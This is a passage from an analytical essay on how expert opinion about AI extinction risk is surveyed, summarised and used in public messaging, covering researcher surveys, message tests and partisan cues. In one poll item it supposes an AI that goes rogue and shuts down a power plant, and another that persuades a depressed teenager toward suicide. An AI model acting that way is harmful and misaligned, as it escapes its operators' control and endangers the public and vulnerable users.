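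| What participants rated | Effect of the 97% message (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How many climate scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Humans are the main cause of climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

People learned what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed only slightly and their support for action hardly changed. The message worked slightly better for people on the right, probably because they had underestimated scientists' agreement more. The participants were not representative of their countries, since about two-thirds had a university degree.

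Researchers have argued for years about whether consensus messages increase support for action. Some studies, mostly American, found that they do, either directly or through intermediate beliefs. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, reanalysed the original 2015 experiment and argued that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their support for action. A later meta-analysis of climate messages in general also found no effect on support.

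This is hard to settle because the expected effect is so small. In the 27-country test, a change of 0.47 in perceived agreement came with a change of 0.10 in belief about the cause, about a fifth as much. If support for action changes by a fifth as much as belief does, the expected effect is 0.02, which is what Većkalov and colleagues found. But they would have needed about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and they had about 3,500. The model could therefore be correct but of little use to a campaign that wants to change votes with a single message.

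### What AI researchers agree about

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the later survey's main results. Both surveys asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

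| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invited researchers who responded | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 72% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were faster than now | 39% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if it continued at the current speed | 27% | 29% |
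| Most optimistic if it were slower | 35% | 34% |

The researchers come closest to a consensus on the need for society to do more research on making AI safe. Large majorities also worry about more familiar dangers. In the newer survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI's power to spread false information, while only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The researchers split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster or slower.

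A sceptic could also find support in these surveys. In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. That low figure is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can think a catastrophe fairly unlikely and worry more about things that are already happening.

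Researchers also disagree about timing, partly because they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. In its June 2026 update, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 researchers, and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed, while only 6% thought superintelligence did. They therefore agreed much more about whether superintelligence exists yet than about whether AGI does.

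The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, tries to describe the whole range of opinion. Its 2026 edition, published months before the attack on Hugging Face, said that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a catastrophic way, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. It also said that experts disagree about how likely such an escape is in future.

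In September 2026, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a joint paper on the future of AI. Agreement between people from rival companies and their critics is notable, but co-authors choose one another, so a joint paper can't show how many other researchers agree with it.

### One result, several summaries

The 2023 figures for extinction or disempowerment, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers, look like two different findings. They come from the same answers. The median is the middle answer when all of them are in order, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. Suppose that nine researchers answer:

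0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40, 68

The middle answer is 5%, while the mean is 146 / 9 = 16.2%. Two very worried people account for most of the difference between the two. These nine answers are invented, but the real ones were lopsided in the same way, since 47% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

The median and the mean are both legitimate summaries of the responses, though campaigners can mislead people with either. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is arguably the better guide for someone who has to act and can't tell which researcher is right, because it gives weight to the possibility that one of the worried researchers is right.

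| What a campaigner could say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "AI researchers say there is a 16% chance that AI will kill us all." | Most gave a lower figure, and the question included disempowerment as well as extinction. |
| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction." | Disempowerment again, and the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond. |
| "The typical AI researcher is 95% sure that humanity will be fine." | The other 95% includes lesser disasters, and nearly half of the researchers gave a risk of 10% or more. |
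| "Two-thirds of AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm." | Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. |

Journalists who weren't campaigning for anything have made similar mistakes. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think theres a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* applied the result to superintelligence, though the survey question was about "future AI advances" in general. In *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile of the survey's leader, Pillay (2024) wrote that AI researchers "all agree" on prioritising safety research, although 30% had not asked for more of it.

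It would also be a mistake to report that researchers now think the risk is twice as high, because a small shift in opinion doubled the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few of them choose 7% or 8%. In 2023, 47% gave at least 10%, just short of the half that would have made 10% the median. In 2024, about 51% did, on three versions of the question combined. The mean rose by only two points.

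AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing such results to a single number and suggests giving two points on the range instead. That advice concerns dates, but it works for risks too:

In December 2024, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About half of those who answered said 10% or more, and about a quarter said 25% or more. Only one in ten invited researchers took part, and nobody knows how accurate such estimates are.

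Campaigners on both sides would probably find this less useful than their own versions.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

A response rate of 15% leaves room for a large bias. About half of those who answered in 2023 gave a risk of 5% or more. Among all invited researchers, that share could be as low as about 8%, if none of those who didn't respond would have given 5% or more, or as high as about 92%, if all of them would have.

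The truth is almost certainly much closer to the middle, for reasons AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and respondents were offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit in protest when extinction came up. The best check is the median among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was also 5%, so people passionate about the subject did not produce that figure.

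This check supports the median more strongly than the mean, which a few very worried respondents could still raise. It does not rule out that researchers who consider such forecasts worthless declined to take part. The newer survey also misses some researchers at the leading AI companies, because it recruited people through academic publications and those researchers now publish less.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey asked about extinction, and one result gives this criticism some support. Grace and colleagues asked a random group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer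 was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In another study, respondents saw examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that only one study has found the effect. This reply reasonably supports the claim that many researchers consider the risk more than negligible, but it gives weaker support to 5% as a measurement.

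Katja Grace told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage". The surveys contradict both the claim that no serious AI researcher is worried and the claim that researchers expect extinction.

### Choosing the experts

A communicator can also get a different figure by choosing different experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which three groups estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The specialists know the arguments best, but people who already thought the risk was high were more likely to join that field. The forecasters have better records, but those records are for questions about the next few years.

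Individual estimates are even easier to select. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These can't be averaged into an expert view because they differ in timeframe and conditions. The campaigning nonprofit Palisade Research also interviewed Irving, along with eleven other current and former AI company staff. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the twelve are not representative, since it found them through its own contacts and people with something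 to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

Definitions of catastrophe vary just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if nothing changes. A catastrophe meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* included that definition but reduced the 18 results to a single "10 per cent chance" and printed it beside Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. A hurried reader could easily mistake the two for the same forecast.

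Even the organisation running a survey can misstate its results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The two differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

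Asking a chatbot instead probably won't avoid these problems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the extinction question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect published polls of experts. Agreement among chatbots therefore shouldn't be counted as additional expert opinion.

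### How people react to disagreement and doubt

In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust, as communicators often worry it will. Giving a range around a number reduced trust in it only slightly, and less than saying in words that the number was uncertain.

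Telling people that experts disagree seems to do more harm than giving them a margin of error. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that messages about experts disagreeing tended to have negative effects, such as lower credibility, while error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive ones. This finding is hard to apply to superintelligence, because a sentence such as "half said 10% or more, and a quarter said 25% or more" looks like a range but describes a disagreement. Nobody knows whether people would react to it as they do to a range or as they do to a disagreement.

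A consensus message can also reduce belief if the number is low. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers randomly told participants that either 97% or only 63% of scientists agreed on climate change or the safety of genetically modified food. They found that beliefs follow perceived agreement. Većkalov and colleagues had a third group read that 88% of climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis, which had no additional effect on belief or worry. One reason may be that people had already guessed close to 88%.

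The share of AI researchers who want more safety research, 72%, is lower than either of those figures. Hearing it could make the public more or less worried, depending on what people assume now. Americans are more pessimistic about AI in general than the experts are. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. An accurate account of expert opinion might therefore reassure many people about AI as a whole while making some of them take the risk of extinction more seriously.

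There is little direct evidence on expert statements about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then answered a moderator's counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

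The talk presented one expert's argument rather than a summary of what experts think. The study, which Soares co-wrote, had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But experts disagree on this question, and a newcomer who feels much surer after an hour may have learned the argument without learning how many specialists reject it.

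### Agreement has to come first

Critics could object that consensus messages about superintelligence are premature. A campaign that says experts agree when they don't is spreading misinformation, even if the danger turns out to be real. Opponents can respond by listing distinguished experts who disagree, and the public may then distrust later claims of consensus, including true ones.

Seth Baum accepted the premise of this objection in 2018. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* he noted that industries attacked the consensus on climate change because it influenced people, but that there was "rather little consensus" on superintelligence to attack. He advised building agreement through research articles, conferences and private correspondence before publicising it. He specified that the agreement should rest on the best possible analysis and not be "consensus for the sake of consensus".

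That condition matters because agreement is evidence only if experts reach it by examining the question. If researchers sign a statement because their colleagues did, or keep quiet because dissent might cost them funding, the number of signatures is weak evidence that the statement is true. A campaign that needs a high percentage has a reason to encourage such conformity and silence. It would be safer to leave the measuring to people who will publish the result whatever it is.

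Experts can also be wrong when they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. A consensus on timing could also go out of date before the survey is published. AI Impacts published its latest survey about 21 months after conducting it.

Baum thought experts would most easily agree that several groups are trying to build AGI. Telling the public about that consensus adds little, because the companies' own announcements are better evidence than a count of experts.

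## Which messages change concern and support

Company announcements can correct the belief that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. Campaigners usually also want to raise or lower people's concern about superintelligence and win support for particular laws. They test messages to find out which ones persuade people, but a persuasive message can be false.

To show that a message changed people's opinions, researchers need to know what similar people would have thought without it. The best way to find out is to decide at random who reads the message and who doesn't. Hoes and Gilardi did this and found that extinction headlines slightly raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe. Most other tests of messages about AI risk have no such comparison group.

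### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and that those about existential risk did worst. They see this as support for their strategy of mobilising the public by talking about jobs and children first.

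They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random. The person chose the most and the least compelling of the four. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition. In its simplest form, the score for a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

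Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as best 700 times and as worst 1,200 times would score −0.14. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero. The scores therefore compare the messages with each other and don't measure whether any of them would lead people to sign a petition.

"Mobilise" therefore meant that people preferred one message to another. Nobody signed anything. The computer picked the sets of messages at random, so the comparison is fair and gives good evidence that these people found the messages about jobs more compelling than those about extinction. But without a group that saw no messages, the study can't show that the extinction messages failed to move them.

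Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, which was about zero without it. Different extinction messages might have done better too.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The case for messages about job loss is also less clear, because people in the focus groups cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

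A theme that loses a forced choice can have nearly as much support as the winner when people are asked about each danger separately. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, asked American voters when AI companies should face major fines. 70% wanted fines if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. However, shutting down a power plant is far less serious than extinction, and wanting a company fined is different from signing a petition.

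### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the same three tendencies they used to explain the search data: avoidance of death, a poor grasp of exponential growth and a lack of personal relevance. The message test didn't measure any of these, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The theory has been less secure since 2022, when a project involving 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants failed to reproduce a classic finding that people who had just thought about their own death defended their country more strongly against a critic. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project tested it. The results of the message test also fit the theory poorly, because messages about weapons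 of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though these weapons also kill people.

Exponential growth bias is better established, and even educated people show it. But it explains the result only if people dismiss the danger because they expect AI to improve slowly. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Many people apparently expected very capable AI without worrying about it, although they may have thought it was a long way off.

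*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested the third explanation on other subjects, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite security with 894. In each, one randomly chosen group wrote a story about their own lives with an AI's help. In the science funding experiment, they imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the satellite experiment, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. A second group read an expert's story on the same general subject, and a third used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effect of the personal story in standard deviations.

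| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More policy support, compared with expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

A personal story reliably made the risk feel closer, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. Support for action rose a lot for satellites but hardly at all for science funding, perhaps because science funding is more politically divisive. The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, and most people know little about superintelligence. But a delayed appointment is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, so a personal story might not work for extinction.

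Even without any psychological bias, people shown both messages may pick one about jobs over one about extinction because they think other problems are more important. That was the most common reason for rejecting the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. However, few people would tell a pollster that they were avoiding the thought of death, so their stated reasons don't rule out avoidance.

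### Warnings from executives and a real attack

The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to show their reactions while they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and finished with six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

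In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious used it in place of the executives' warnings. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the new version had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

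The account of the attack may well explain the difference between the rounds, but we can't tell from these groups, because Engagious changed other things as well. In the August script, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't believed about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Participants weren't assigned to the scripts at random, and two weeks or more of news separated the rounds. Engagious's summary gives neither the scores nor the number of participants.

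In the July results, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

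Toscano and Stone showed voters statements about AI by five well-known people, with the names removed. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" did best, with 60% agreeing. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people got 44%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32%. Because voters didn't see the names, the results don't show whether the pope is a good messenger. A proper test of messengers would use the same words and change only the name attached to them.

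### What one argument can do

In a 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked around 570 Americans in four rounds how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. Each person then read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous and answered again. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its survey as small and scrappy and the first results as confusing. People were three times as likely to lower their estimates as to raise them, though many called the argument fairly compelling. In that first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. When it removed them in later rounds, people raised their estimates slightly more often than they lowered them. The average estimate in the main round rose by only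 about 1.3 points.

The Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares gave a talk and answered objections, also compared estimates before and after.

| | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, with counterarguments | 40 | 18% | 30% | 53% |
| AI Impacts, main round without them | 500 | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Harvard event | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% |

In the main AI Impacts round, roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each had been equally likely to do either, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had no overall effect. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same point twice. Those who chose between ranges gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%"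 and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

The dummy argument about music was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. This makes it less clear what people mean when they call a message compelling, and the Seismic ranking was based entirely on such judgments. Asking people to choose directly between messages may be more reliable than asking them to rate each one, but neither method measures whether anyone's opinion has changed.

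The argument from expert opinion did worst. One possible reason is that it cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who lowered their estimate towards 5% may have been responding reasonably to the information, although a campaigner who wanted more alarm would count that as a failure. Messages about expert consensus can also raise support for AI, as they did in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026).

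Wilson's results look much more impressive, but he didn't measure people's concern beforehand or include a comparison group that read something unrelated. He had 100 Americans read one of four short texts and asked how it had affected them, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family.

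Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so he could compare them fairly. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Wilson interprets his effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as proof that the texts moderately increased concern, but that statistic measures how much the texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had increased concern by the same amount, however large.

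At Harvard, the average change in attendees' estimates depended strongly on how much they had already heard about the subject. Estimates rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. The average fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts because two of them lowered their estimates by about 20 points each. Attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a small change of mind could appear as a large change in their estimate.

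Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have called themselves beginners because they now realised how little they had known, so part of the pattern could come from the order of the questions. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had come to hear, though anonymous answers would have reduced it. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who stayed to fill in the second may have liked the event more. Kestin and Soares also had a stake in the result, since one gave the talk and the other moderated it. They calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to raise estimates than if rises and falls were equally likely. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out social pressure.

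The two studies differ most in how people responded to counterarguments. The AI Impacts participants read objections without answers and lowered their estimates. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but their estimates still rose. Soares could answer each objection, so people may be persuaded by whichever side speaks last. The audience had also chosen to attend, which could explain the difference equally well. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive an argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

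### The race with China

Changing the name of the technology seems to matter little. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly gave each a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management. Average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", where 2 meant total agreement (GovAI's *Appendix C*). The other labels lowered this by 0.03 and 0.09, which could easily be chance. But people already had some idea of what robots were in 2018, and "superintelligence" describes a more powerful technology than "AI" does, so that label could make more difference.

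In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about an arms race between the United States and China. Randomly chosen groups read that America should stay ahead, that a race could lead to catastrophic war, or that AI should benefit all humanity, while a fourth group read no message. The warning about war reduced support for spending more on military AI, but the other messages had little effect. People generally saw no contradiction between spending more and cooperating with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that communicating the dangers of a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs".

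Later polls suggest that Americans still want both stricter AI rules and American leadership in AI, so campaigners on either side can accurately cite majority support. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted America to keep its lead. In June 2026, only 22% told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was unimportant. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll with the opposite emphasis, commissioned by a coalition of artists whose livelihoods AI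 threatens.

None of these polls tested whether mentioning China changes people's minds, because none compared people who saw the argument with people who didn't. Engagious found that some conservative men feared American rules would restrain America while China carried on, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This suggests that they objected to America restraining itself alone, and that proposing an international agreement might answer the argument about China.

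### When a party takes a side

A party cue is a sign of where a political party stands, such as a politician's endorsement. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises research finding that cues tend to influence voters more when the issue is complex, when they know little about it, or when the politician's beliefs seem close to their own. Superintelligence is complex, and few voters know much about it.

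In a 2013 study, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus showed that party cues can outweigh the strength of an argument. As *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design, participants read strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. Some were told nothing about the parties' positions, some that the parties differed moderately, and some that they were far apart. People followed the stronger argument unless they were told that the parties were far apart. In that case they followed their own party, even where its argument was weak, and felt more confident in their opinions. If the parties became that divided over superintelligence, improving the argument would do little good.

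A party can use a worry that voters share, such as concern about jobs, to win support for itself. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which 50% of Trump voters wanted the government to put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for technology companies, while 24% wanted the reverse. Blue Rose, which advises Democrats, also tested more than 1,000 videos in survey experiments. Videos that combined AI with attacks on corporations and billionaires raised support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other subjects did. One sample script claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years.

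ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that estimates from employment research are nowhere near that figure. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict regulation of technology, accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation", but that charge would require evidence that Blue Rose knew the claim was false. ITIF accepts that people's economic fears are real. Even an accurate version of the video could divide people by party, because Republicans may conclude that worrying about AI is something Democrats do if Democrats run many advertisements like it.

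A concern can stay bipartisan if politicians in both parties take it up. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and asked each one about a candidate whose party and position on AI they had chosen at random. Harris voters were more likely to support a Democrat who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Trump voters were more likely to support a Republican who did. Limits on state regulation were less popular, especially among Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of how they will vote, and their institute had campaigned against such limits. The experiment also didn't include superintelligence.

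Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who criticised the evidence on consensus messages, proposes keeping party cues away from scientific subjects from the start. His main example is two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses. American health officials added the hepatitis B vaccine to the routine childhood schedule with little political controversy, and most parents heard about it from a doctor. When the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, its manufacturer lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Parents learned about it through a political fight, and many took their side's position. Kahan concludes that science communicators should pay attention to who introduces a subject to the public, as well as to their own message.

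Two vaccines are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. The HPV vaccine was initially for girls approaching their teens, while hepatitis B vaccination starts in infancy, so parents were more likely to associate the HPV vaccine with sex. Campaigners can no longer fully follow Kahan's advice on superintelligence, because the president has called the danger a hoax and any law will need politicians to argue for it. They can still avoid politicising the issue further by recruiting supporters from both parties and not tying their warning to one party's economic programme. They can also warn people in advance that politicians may try to politicise the evidence. In experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes, Toby Bolsen and Druckman found in 2015 that such warnings helped people keep using scientific information.

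There is little sign that left and right must disagree about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment in which political ideology did not shape support for regulation. Attacking the rich needn't divide people either. *UK Compass*, a British report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, tested five policy messages, and only an attack on billionaires appealed to voters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A similar message in the Blue Rose videos helped one party, but those videos ended by telling people whose side to take.

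### Where the studies agree and conflict

The table ranks the main studies of AI messages by how far they can show that a message caused a change.

| Study | Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Random groups, including one that read no arms-race message | Immediate effect of a message |
| Toscano and Stone | Random candidates | Effect of a candidate's position on stated voting plans |
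| AI Impacts | Before and after, with a dummy argument | Whether arguments have large effects |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Random sets of messages | Which message people prefer |
| Wilson | Random texts, no unrelated text | Large differences between texts |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, no comparison group | That estimates rose, but not why |
| Engagious | Two scripts at different times | Ideas worth testing |

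Blue Rose's experiments might belong near the top, but they measured support for a party rather than opinions about AI.

In studies that asked ordinary Americans to estimate the risk before and after an argument, most people gave the same answer both times. Even at Harvard, where people heard about an hour of argument and discussion, six in ten didn't change their estimate. Across the studies, people also found familiar dangers easier to accept. In the AI Impacts survey, arguments about people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a rival species. Similarly, messages about jobs and children did well in the Seismic test.

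The studies disagree mainly on whether talk of catastrophe can work at all. The Seismic ranking suggests that campaigners should avoid it, while Engagious found that people took it seriously once they had heard about a real attack. These results may be compatible, because the Seismic test took place nine months before the attack, when campaigners warning of extinction had no comparable event to cite. Repeating that test with a message about Hugging Face would be cheap. Adding a group that sees no messages and asking everyone again a month later would also show whether the winning message makes people do anything and how long its effect lasts, which none of the studies in the table has settled.

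## When winning attention costs accuracy

The message that moves people most could leave them with more false beliefs than they had before, even if nobody lies. A speaker competing for attention has reasons to choose the most striking case, leave out doubts, predict a specific year and shorten the explanation. People who are alarmed about superintelligence and people who dismiss the danger both do all of this.

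False stories may also spread more easily than true ones. In a 2018 study of about 126,000 chains of tweets spreading stories that fact-checkers had examined, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, perhaps because the false ones were more novel. Fact-checkers choose contested stories, so the figure may not apply to news in general.

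### Striking cases and confident claims

People judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Campaigners can exploit this. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm from AI "regardless of how common they may be", and they acknowledge that the death of the teenager Adam Raine may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. His death is a good reason to ask how chatbots respond to unhappy teenagers, but a parent who hears only about the death doesn't learn how large the risk is. Campaigners can tell the story and also give the best available estimate of the risk, or say that there isn't one.

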